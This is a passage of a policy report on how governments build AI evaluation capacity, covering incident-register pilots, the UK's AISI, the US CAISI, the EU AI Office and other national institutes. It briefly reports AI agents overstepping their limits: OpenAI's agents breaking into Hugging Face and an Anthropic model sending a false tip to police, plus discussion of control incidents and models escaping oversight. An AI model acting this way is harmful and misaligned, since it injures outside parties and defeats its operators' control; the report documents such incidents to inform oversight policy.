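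These channels will not produce the register that Whittlestone and Clark had in mind. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action counts as instructed if an attacker tricked the agent into it. The visa applications seem to fit the definition. Deepfakes made by fraudsters and bad medical advice from chatbots do not, though they may hurt more people. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, so the reports could reveal problems before they cause harm.

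Reporting laws elsewhere have had gaps too. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) reports that Californian officials said the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. GovAI wants reporting to include near misses and incidents during training and internal use. In May 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute still listed the difficulty of measuring downstream harms as a problem for Britain's public sector, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

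A duty to report does not help much if the company hasn't noticed the incident. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company didn't detect it until late September. Companies may also be reluctant to write candid reports because, as Hoefer notes, a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to show what the company knew and when. GovAI therefore recommends trying out legal protection for companies that report early and frankly. A pilot would be a good place to test this, since the government could compare reports made with and without the protection.

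### Setting up the pilot

As a first pilot, our health ministry could keep a register of harms involving AI tools in its hospitals. It should first name the official who will use the findings, in this case the director who must decide next spring whether hospitals have to report errors involving AI tools. Whittlestone and Clark suggest asking departments what they need before looking for measures. If nobody can name a decision that the findings would affect, the ministry should choose another pilot.

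The team and the director then write the question together. It should be narrow enough for a small team to answer, such as "How many patients were harmed by errors involving AI tools last year, and what share of those cases do we know about?" "How is AI affecting patients?" is too broad. They also need to define "error", "AI tool" and "harm", because otherwise two analysts might classify the same complaint differently.

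The next choice is what to measure, and a count of cases is often a poor measure. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) explains that if reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, or use may have doubled. Regulators can calculate crashes per million miles for self-driving cars because they know the mileage, but nobody keeps a comparable figure for most uses of AI. The ministry could ask hospitals how many consultations involved an AI tool, but for the director's decision it mainly needs to know how many cases its records miss.

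The ministry should fix a generous time limit and budget before work starts. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites interviews with financial regulators that had set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision. Almost two-thirds said they had significantly underestimated the resources needed. Mulani and Whittlestone's team of three is a reasonable size for a register too, perhaps with a doctor in place of one of the AI experts. Six months would leave the director time to use the result.

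Finally, the team and the director need to agree in writing, before they see any data, which results would end the pilot and which would extend it. A team that has spent six months on a register will probably find reasons to continue. For example, they might agree to extend the pilot for a year, with compulsory reports from hospitals, if the ministry's sources have found less than 70% of the estimated cases. Otherwise, the pilot would end and the ministry would rely on its existing records.

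### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. During the pilot, the register receives reports of 120 separate cases. A second analyst, who has not seen the register, searches the news and finds 80 cases from the same year, 24 of which are also in the register.

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many cases both sources missed. Biologists use it to count fish: they catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. Here, the register contains 24 of the 80 news cases, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all cases, its 120 cases are 30% of the total:

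Estimated total = 120 × 80 / 24 = 400

The two sources together yielded 176 different cases (120 + 80 − 24), which is 44% of 400. Under the agreed rule, the ministry extends the pilot.

The calculation assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that a case in the register is no more or less likely than any other to appear in the news. This is probably false, because a death is more likely than a short delay in treatment to reach both a journalist and the register. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, part of a project that classifies entries in the AI Incident Database, warns that voluntary reporting inevitably gives that database some sampling bias. If both sources over-represent dramatic cases, they overlap more than independent sources would. We divide by the overlap, so the estimate comes out too low.

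Suppose there were really 520 cases, 120 dramatic and 400 quiet. The register lists a third of the dramatic cases and a fifth of the quiet ones. The news reports half of the dramatic cases and a twentieth of the quiet ones. Within each group, whether the register lists a case is independent of whether the news reports it.

| Cases | True number | In the register | In the news | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
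| Dramatic | 120 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Quiet | 400 | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| All | 520 | 120 | 80 | 24 |

The ministry sees the same totals as before and estimates 400 cases, which is 120 too few. It has found 34% of the true total, not the 44% its estimate implies. If its analysts sort the cases by severity first, they correctly estimate 40 × 60 / 20 = 120 dramatic cases and 80 × 20 / 4 = 400 quiet ones. Real data would be harder to sort cleanly, and an estimate based on four shared cases would be very uncertain.

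The ministry should not compare the OECD's database with a news search, because the database consists of news reports and the two would almost inevitably overlap. Patient complaints would be a better second source. Countries already do something similar for workplace injuries, supplementing employers' official reports with surveys of households and employers.

Other errors make the estimate too high. The overlap will be too small if hospitals report only cases that the press has not covered, or if analysts fail to recognise one case under two descriptions. Even if the sources are independent, chance leaves a range of roughly 280 to 500 cases under the standard formula, because there are only 24 matches. At 280, the ministry would have found 63% of cases, still below the 70% it had set. The share would exceed 70% only if the analysts had overlooked at least 19 matches. The director should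 therefore have someone recheck the matching before she makes reporting compulsory.

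## Placing the unit in a ministry or standards agency: the United Kingdom and the United States

A pilot team can work temporarily in the department that requested its work, but a permanent unit needs a parent body that will sign its agreements with AI companies and defend its budget every year. Britain and the United States both founded such a unit in November 2023. The British unit, AISI, is part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), while the American unit, CAISI, is part of NIST, a standards agency within the Commerce Department. Three years later, AISI is several times larger and seems to have more influence on its government, though its place in a ministry explains only part of this.

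### What each home offers

A unit in a ministry answers to a politician with a seat in cabinet. If she cares about the unit, she can find it money and staff within weeks, and its findings can reach her the same day. Other departments are also more likely to answer a request made in her name. The drawback is that she has a political programme, which now often includes attracting AI companies. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is responsible for both monitoring AI and attracting AI business. Its February 2025 press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new remit for AISI and an agreement with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, on using AI to help the economy grow.

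A standards agency has standing as a neutral technical body. NIST develops measurement methods and voluntary standards, and it can't fine anybody, so a company risks less by showing it an unfinished model. NIST has also tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems, which makes it easier to believe than a minister's office when a company disputes a test result. But a standards agency is further than a ministry from the people who make decisions, and they are free to ignore it.

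Neither placement gives the unit legal powers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI still cannot compel companies to share their models. CAISI cannot do so either. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis in Transformer, says that nobody in the federal government or the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it.

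### Britain: from one researcher to a directorate

In the spring of 2023, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had roughly 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience in the field and had paused his PhD to join in April. In June, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the new Foundation Model Taskforce, which was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September.

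The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report after 11 weeks. Its researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience at the frontier, which Hogarth presented as an order-of-magnitude increase in state capacity. This measure is generous, because a handful of senior recruits can supply 50 years of experience, and it doesn't show how many tests the team had finished. Still, few governments have hired any team of specialists that quickly.

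The Taskforce was formally an ordinary part of DSIT, but it also had close ties to Downing Street. The ministry's most senior civil servant was responsible for the Taskforce's spending, DSIT ministers answered for it in Parliament, and the Treasury's usual controls and the ministry's conflict-of-interest rules applied. But Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State. The Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office, and Downing Street's data science team helped provide the computing power. The Prime Minister himself announced that the leading companies would give the Taskforce access to their models. Much of the Taskforce's speed therefore came from Downing Street, and a country that copies the arrangement without an interested head of government should expect slower progress.

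The Taskforce was close to the security services from the beginning. Its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser, as well as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and a leading family doctor. The Taskforce also bought in or borrowed expertise from outside organisations, including ARC Evals (now METR) and the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits.

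The AI Safety Institute, a directorate of DSIT, replaced the Taskforce in November 2023, the month of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. By November 2026 it had been renamed the AI Security Institute and was advertising that it had more than 100 technical staff, at least five times as many people as Clark had thought the Taskforce needed. It promised recruits "substantial" computing resources but gave no figure.

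AISI's annual budget is also uncertain. Transformer put it at almost six times CAISI's, while Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press story, reported that it was about eight times as large in November 2026. CAISI gets $10 million a year, so AISI's budget would be roughly $60 million to $80 million, or £45 million to £60 million at the October 2026 exchange rate. The two estimates may refer to different budget years.

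The institute changed its name in February 2025, seven months after Labour replaced the Conservatives in government. Peter Kyle, then the Secretary of State, announced at the Munich Security Conference that "Safety" would become "Security". The institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and was to work with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

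Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. That may be roughly true of its model testing, since the Taskforce had worked on cyber and biological risks from the start. But the Taskforce had brought in two researchers from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to develop "social evaluations", which would naturally include tests of bias. After February 2025, a ministry that wanted such tests had to get them from another source.

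Being inside government has given AISI good connections. Transformer reported that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and that its interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. AISI has no regulatory powers, but it contributes to the work of regulators and works with other agencies. These connections give its staff regular chances to explain results to the people making decisions, though they do not prove that AISI changes those decisions.

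### The October 2026 money

On 24 October 2026 the British government promised AISI an extra £120 million from a package worth some £600 million, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. The extra money, around $160 million, is more than five times what CAISI has received since it began. Reports of the announcement did not specify how many years the money covers. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year to a budget of perhaps £60 million.

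The same package provides £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The lab will have a different legal form, that of an independent non-profit, according to the government announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Anthropic and OpenAI have together promised it up to £200 million, mostly in credits for their models. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees a government strategy of forming institutions outside existing departments.

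The non-profit form suits the lab better than it would suit AISI. The lab builds things with the companies' models, so accepting gifts from them creates little conflict of interest. AISI has to report when those models are dangerous, and a large gift from a company it tests would give people a reason to doubt its results.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider AISI highly effective but think it depends too much on early access to models. It lost that access to new American models for 17 days in the autumn of 2026. They want AISI to help build Britain's private market for testing and checking AI systems, for instance by maintaining Inspect, its free testing software, as a common standard. Ministers would have to widen its remit first. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, which may be the larger risk. A unit with new money and a good reputation will get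 requests from every department, and many of those requests will have little to do with frontier models.

### The United States: an institute at NIST

The US AI Safety Institute existed because of President Biden's executive order on AI, not a law, but it survived when President Trump revoked the order. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports his complaint that national security had been used to justify censorship and regulation. He gave the centre a new emphasis on American competitiveness and threats from foreign AI.

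In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The centre was renamed again and is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Most writing about it uses the older name, CAISI.

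CAISI has 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts CAISI's funding at $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. That is about $330,000 to $500,000 per employee a year to cover all costs, including salaries and the computing power for its tests.

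Congress has never defined CAISI's purpose. Its tasks come from Lutnick's announcement, which lists six, and the White House's AI Action Plan, which adds 15, including testing models for chemical and biological dangers and helping organise a hackathon. The America First Policy Institute complains that the centre has "more missions than people". Some of the 21 tasks overlap, but there is still close to one for every employee.

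The tasks also weaken the neutrality that a standards agency is supposed to bring. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact with the government for testing. The centre is to lead unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. If it finds an American model safe, a foreign regulator may reasonably wonder whether its other duties influenced the result.

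### CAISI's agreements, directors and reports

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements cover tests before and after release, and build on earlier ones that CAISI renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives. CAISI also works with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, so outsiders can no longer check the terms. Transformer, which reported the removal, also found that CAISI was still testing models.

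CAISI's leadership has been less stable than its testing. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer says that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

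In June 2026, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The Associated Press later wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing research. That is a little too broad, because NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, and the practices for AI incidents that NIST and two security agencies published in October also carried CAISI's name. NIST also lists an April evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and a joint exercise with AISI.

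CAISI's public work now consists mainly of general guidance and assessments of Chinese models. This matches the priorities NIST (2026) presented in March, which included promoting American AI abroad and tracking competition with China. But American companies make many of the models that most worry American officials, and the public learns little about what CAISI finds in them. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports had stopped.

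### The White House's own reviews

While CAISI lost visibility, the White House set up another system for reviewing models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets companies volunteer their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes that the order expressly rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence.

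Trump gave the job of designing these reviews to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, although CAISI already had the staff, agreements and test methods to run them. The three agencies only have to consult NIST, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. They also develop the classified test of cyber ability that determines which models the reviews cover.

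There is a reasonable argument for this. The NSA knows far more than NIST about how states break into computers, and publishing the test could help attackers. CAISI's remit is limited to leading unclassified evaluations. But secrecy makes errors harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the evaluations and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to models. In September the White House still hadn't published the testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

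Classified testing also needs secure computers. In 2025 the US military's Central Command bought 28 advanced AI chips for its classified work. Its chief data officer said that, as far as he knew, nobody else in the Defense Department had as much computing power on classified networks. The America First Policy Institute contrasts this with commercial data centres that hold tens of thousands of the same chips. The NSA may have more than he knew of, but other agencies could easily run short of computing power for classified tests.

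The US government's response to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models suggests that a technically competent unit may do little to shape policy. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the models. CAISI is part of the department and seems to have tested one of the models days earlier, but Transformer concluded that its evaluations had little influence. A small group with access to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary and several business leaders, fought over the decision. CAISI also had only a marginal role in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

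### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a temporary group to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the group, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* names three other members, none from the Commerce Department: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and the director of the federal personnel office.

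The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do about them. It will also review how companies report breaches, but it is not a regulator or a laboratory. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the Force's charter allows the president to extend its work or transfer it to another body. CAISI would be an obvious candidate for the technical part, but the administration has not said that CAISI will get it.

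In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISI, so it is unclear which office this is and how much it controls. CAISI is still formally part of NIST.

Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the unit more attention and money, as closeness to the Prime Minister did for the British Taskforce. But Hogarth published his reporting line in the Taskforce's progress report, along with the job titles of the people accountable for its money. If the reporting line is informal, Congress doesn't know whom to question when a finding is suppressed.

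### A bill to put CAISI into law

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice CAISI's present budget but about a quarter of AISI's by the Associated Press's comparison. The full House and the Senate must still approve the bill, and Congress would then have to appropriate the money separately.

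Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million a year. He proposed an amendment for that sum in committee but withdrew it because he could not yet say exactly what CAISI would require. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it. In July Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the committee that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop. OpenAI has also asked for more money for the centre.

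People want the law for opposite reasons. The America First Policy Institute wants to protect CAISI from a future administration that might assign it work on diversity and bias, and would have Congress forbid such work. The critics who spoke to the Associated Press are worried about the present administration. A law could address both concerns, depending on its text, but if it only establishes CAISI and lists what it should study, the president can still dismiss a director after four days and leave its reports unpublished.

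### The two units compared

| | AISI (United Kingdom) | CAISI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Directorate of the science ministry | Centre within NIST, a standards agency of the Commerce Department |
| Origin | Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023; institute since November 2023 | US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 |
| "Safety" removed from the name | February 2025 | June 2025 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (November 2026) | 20 to 30 full-time staff (2026) |
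| Yearly budget | Roughly $60 million to $80 million (2026 estimates) | $10 million (fiscal 2026) |
| New money | £120 million promised in October 2026 | $20 million a year in a bill before Congress |
| Legal basis | Part of a ministry, with no power to demand models | No law of its own and no power to demand models |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Links to the top of government | Chief technology officer also advises the Prime Minister | Informal reporting to a White House office, according to two former officials |
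| Director in 2026 | Interim director with a GCHQ background | One removed, one resigned, then an acting head |

Britain's quick start is a good argument for having a powerful sponsor, but a weaker one for placing the unit in a ministry. CAISI's small size reflects three years of flat funding, and a small budget would have limited it in a ministry too. Being in a ministry does seem to help the British unit after a test is finished, because its staff already work with the officials who will use the result. An American unit could get some of this benefit by placing staff in the departments it serves.

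In the United States, placing the unit in a standards agency did not protect its scientists' independence. The White House removed Burns and halted the reports despite NIST's reputation. AISI has had less disruption, but its legal position is no stronger, since a minister was able to rewrite its remit in a speech. Most of the companies it tests are American, so British ministers usually have less to lose from an unwelcome result than the White House does, and less reason to interfere. A government that wants an independent unit should settle in advance, preferably by law, who can dismiss its head and who can block a report, whether the unit is in a ministry or a standards agency.

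Both units survived a change of governing party by focusing more on national security, which parties of the left and right were willing to fund. This narrowed their remits. A labour ministry can't expect either unit to tell it which jobs are disappearing, and Britain is setting up a separate AI Economics Institute to study that.

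## Placing the unit in a regulator or a network: the European Union and other countries

AISI and CAISI can ask a company for access to a model but cannot require it. The European Union has put its technical staff inside the body that enforces its AI law, where they work beside lawyers who can demand access to a model and fine its developer. Most other countries with an AI institute have set up a smaller, cheaper office that draws on existing laboratories and ministries.

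### The EU AI Office and its safety unit

The AI Office is part of the digital policy department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units and two advisers. Two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for AI safety, do most of the enforcement. The other four mostly promote AI, for instance in robotics and health. So the Office, like Britain's science ministry, supports the industry it monitors, and its total headcount doesn't show how many people track frontier models.

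Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament in 2026 that the AI Office employed more than 140 people. A little over 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 people in July. About six months before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff in the whole Office, about 30 of whom were working on the AI Act.

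The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for about 40 contract staff in 2027, shows which skills the Office thinks it needs. It lists ten kinds of technology specialist. Some would test models or try to break their safeguards. Others would study the chips and data centres that AI runs on, survey its social effects, or do forecasting and horizon scanning. The call also seeks lawyers, paralegals and people to track the Office's requests to each company and the deadlines for replies. A unit without legal powers could manage with far fewer of these legal and administrative staff.

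A technology specialist's tasks run from writing benchmarks to joining the teams that investigate suspected breaches of the Act. The main attraction of this design is that a test result can go straight to a colleague with the power to act on it. But engineers who are preparing evidence for a case have less time to test new models. Companies may also be less frank with the Office than with AISI, because a bad result they volunteer could become evidence against them. The Office seems aware of this. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission official who said that it intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

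### The scientific panel and the contractors

The Office draws on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve two-year terms in a personal capacity, and most work in universities. The panel advises on how to classify and test models. It can also send the Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning of a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

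At least 80% of the panel must come from the EU or a few closely associated countries such as Norway, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Ten of the 60 members come from elsewhere, going by the nationalities the European Commission lists. They include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, and Miles Brundage, an American who used to work on policy at OpenAI. Through the panel, the Office can therefore get help from people it could not hire under its call for contract staff, which is open only to EU citizens.

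On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on models escaping human control, whether models can still be monitored, and AI systems that improve AI systems. This was less than three months after OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. That is fairly quick for a committee whose members have other jobs, but too slow for the Office to rely on during an incident.

The Office pays contractors to do part of the testing. The tender was worth €9.08 million and had six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider social harm. The sixth covers evaluations of AI agents. If the Commission spread the money evenly over the lots and three years, each lot would get about €500,000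 a year, enough for a handful of specialists.

FAR.AI, an American non-profit, leads the consortium for CBRN risks and describes its three-year plan in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). It will hold workshops with the Office to work out how somebody might use a model to make a weapon, and when the Office should worry. It will also adapt existing tests to those scenarios, measure how much models could help an attacker, and brief the Commission regularly on new models and incidents. The new evaluation tools that contractors develop under the tender are private to the Commission, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a copy of the notice on the procurement portal AuftragSelect. Like the hidden data in NIST's testbed programme, these tools should stay out of developers' training data.

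The panel and the contractors overlap. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, sits on the panel, and so does Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a subcontractor in FAR.AI's consortium. The Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest. Banning any overlap might leave it with weaker advisers, because so few people work in this field, but such members should probably stay out of the panel's discussions of their own organisations' tests.

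### The Joint Research Centre and the planned evaluation capacity

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the European Commission's own science service. It already houses a centre that studies the algorithms of large online platforms and has a seat on the board where member states coordinate their work on the AI Act. Under the Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the JRC and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were due to develop a secure testing platform by the end of 2026.

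Public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure could use this platform to test how well an AI model finds and repairs flaws in simulated copies of their systems. They would supply their own model access and tools and cover their own costs. This would suit our health ministry, which could try out a model without exposing a working hospital network. It would be less useful to the AI Office, because the Commission does not intend the platform for checking whether models comply with the Act.

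The Commission wants a separate European evaluation capacity for that work. It notes in its plan that most leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU. It expects the new capacity to be operational in 2027, after a call for proposals. The capacity would evaluate models and safeguards to help developers comply with the EU's code of practice, and give early warning of risks. If developers pay for the evaluations, it will face the same conflict of interest as private auditors, so it would be better for the Commission to decide who pays before choosing among the proposals.

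### Is the Office large enough?

Most outside observers think the EU's AI safety unit has too few staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) says the New York Times reported in September 2026 that staff and budget constraints had hampered enforcement, and that the unit still had only about 40 people. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* ("EU becomes the world's AI police") cites a researcher's estimate that about 35 people supervise the most capable models, and says the job probably needs more than 150. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* ("The EU AI Act has 36 officials"), from the Czech site AI Founders (2026), reports that eight think tanks have asked for 160 staff by 2030, and predicts that the present team will act mainly on complaints. Voss, who had wanted more than 200 people implementing the Act, said this autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

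Many of these critics already wanted a strong AI Act, and a target such as 160 is a judgement about how much supervision is enough. The comparison with Britain is harder to dismiss. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, though it has no law to enforce. It also started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, though the two sums may cover different periods. If 40 people supervised ten developers, each developer would have four people to read its reports, check its tests and follow up its incidents across five kinds of risk.

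The Office has nonetheless used its powers early. In late August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on their incidents. It had also presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to one of the Act's advisory bodies. It has called for proposals on how evaluators could work inside AI companies, ahead of a workshop in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

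A small team can send questions to 30 companies, but checking the answers takes far more people. In November The Future Society and other groups complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. More staff would not resolve uncertainty about what the law covers, however. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it is unclear whether it applied to the break-in at Hugging Face.

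It is unclear how fast the Office will grow. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported plans for 53 more people, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that 38 people were joining to monitor AI companies. The 40 or so contract jobs for 2027, which include lawyers and paralegals, depend on the budget. Some posts may be included in more than one of these figures. The safety unit still had about 40 people in September, so few of the 38 can have started there by then.

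### Institutes that draw on existing laboratories

France comes closest to a pure network. In January 2025 the government created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating and securing AI, without setting up a new legal body. The Prime Minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it with the economy ministry. Four existing organisations do the work: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a team of government data scientists that helps regulators.

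A French health ministry could take its test of hospital software to INESIA. ANSSI might plant the flaws, and LNE could run the test the same way on each new model. The ministry would get experienced people, some with security clearance, without hiring anybody. But each organisation has its own director, budget and backlog. If ANSSI is busy with a real attack on a hospital when the next leading model comes out, the ministry may have to wait for its result. A coordinator who controls no staff can do little except appeal to someone more senior, which is a good reason to place the office near the Prime Minister.

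Canada opened its AI safety institute within the innovation ministry in November 2024. The National Research Council, a state laboratory, carries out research projects that the government chooses, while CIFAR, a research organisation, funds projects that academics propose. CIFAR's funding brings in good scientists who would never become civil servants, but a minister with an urgent question will have to rely on the National Research Council.

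Japan, South Korea and Singapore each placed their institute inside one technical body, which makes it easier to see who is responsible. Japan chose its Information-technology Promotion Agency, which already worked on computer security, and about ten ministries and agencies help steer the institute. The institute's early publications were mainly guides to evaluating AI systems and to red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. South Korea chose ETRI, a large state electronics laboratory. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for an AI safety institute, which gives the Korean institute a legal basis that AISI and CAISI lack. The science ministry remains responsible for enforcement.

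In 2024 Singapore's government designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. A university is an unusual place for a government function, since its researchers are not in daily contact with ministers. But the centre already had researchers working on trustworthy technology, and Singapore soon led tests in which much larger countries took part.

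The table gives the dates, staff numbers and funding that governments had announced by the end of 2025, so it shows what each body was promised rather than what it has now.

| Country | Date | Home | Staff | Budget | Powers over developers | Does it test models itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Created January 2025 | Prime Minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | Those of its four members | Unclear | None of its own | Yes, through its members |
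| Japan | Opened February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | About 30, with plans to double | Unclear | None | Yes, in joint tests |
| South Korea | Opened November 2024 | ETRI, a state laboratory | About 30 planned | Unclear | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act | Yes |
| Singapore | Designated May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Unclear | S$50 million for the host centre, from 2022 | None | Yes, and it leads joint tests |
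| Canada | Opened November 2024 | Innovation ministry | Unclear | C$50 million over five years | None | Yes, in joint tests |
| India | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the IT ministry | Spread over universities and other partners | Part of the mission's budget | None | Mostly funds others to build tools |
| Australia | Announced November 2025, to open in early 2026 | Industry ministry | Unclear | A$29.9 million | None | Planned; Australian experts had already joined the joint tests |
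| China | Presented February 2025 | An association of existing universities and institutes | Those of its members | Unclear | None of its own | Its members do |

By the middle of 2025, institutes in France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada had all helped to test models. India and Australia had promised more than they had built. China is harder to classify because its association mainly represents the country abroad, while the members continue their own research.

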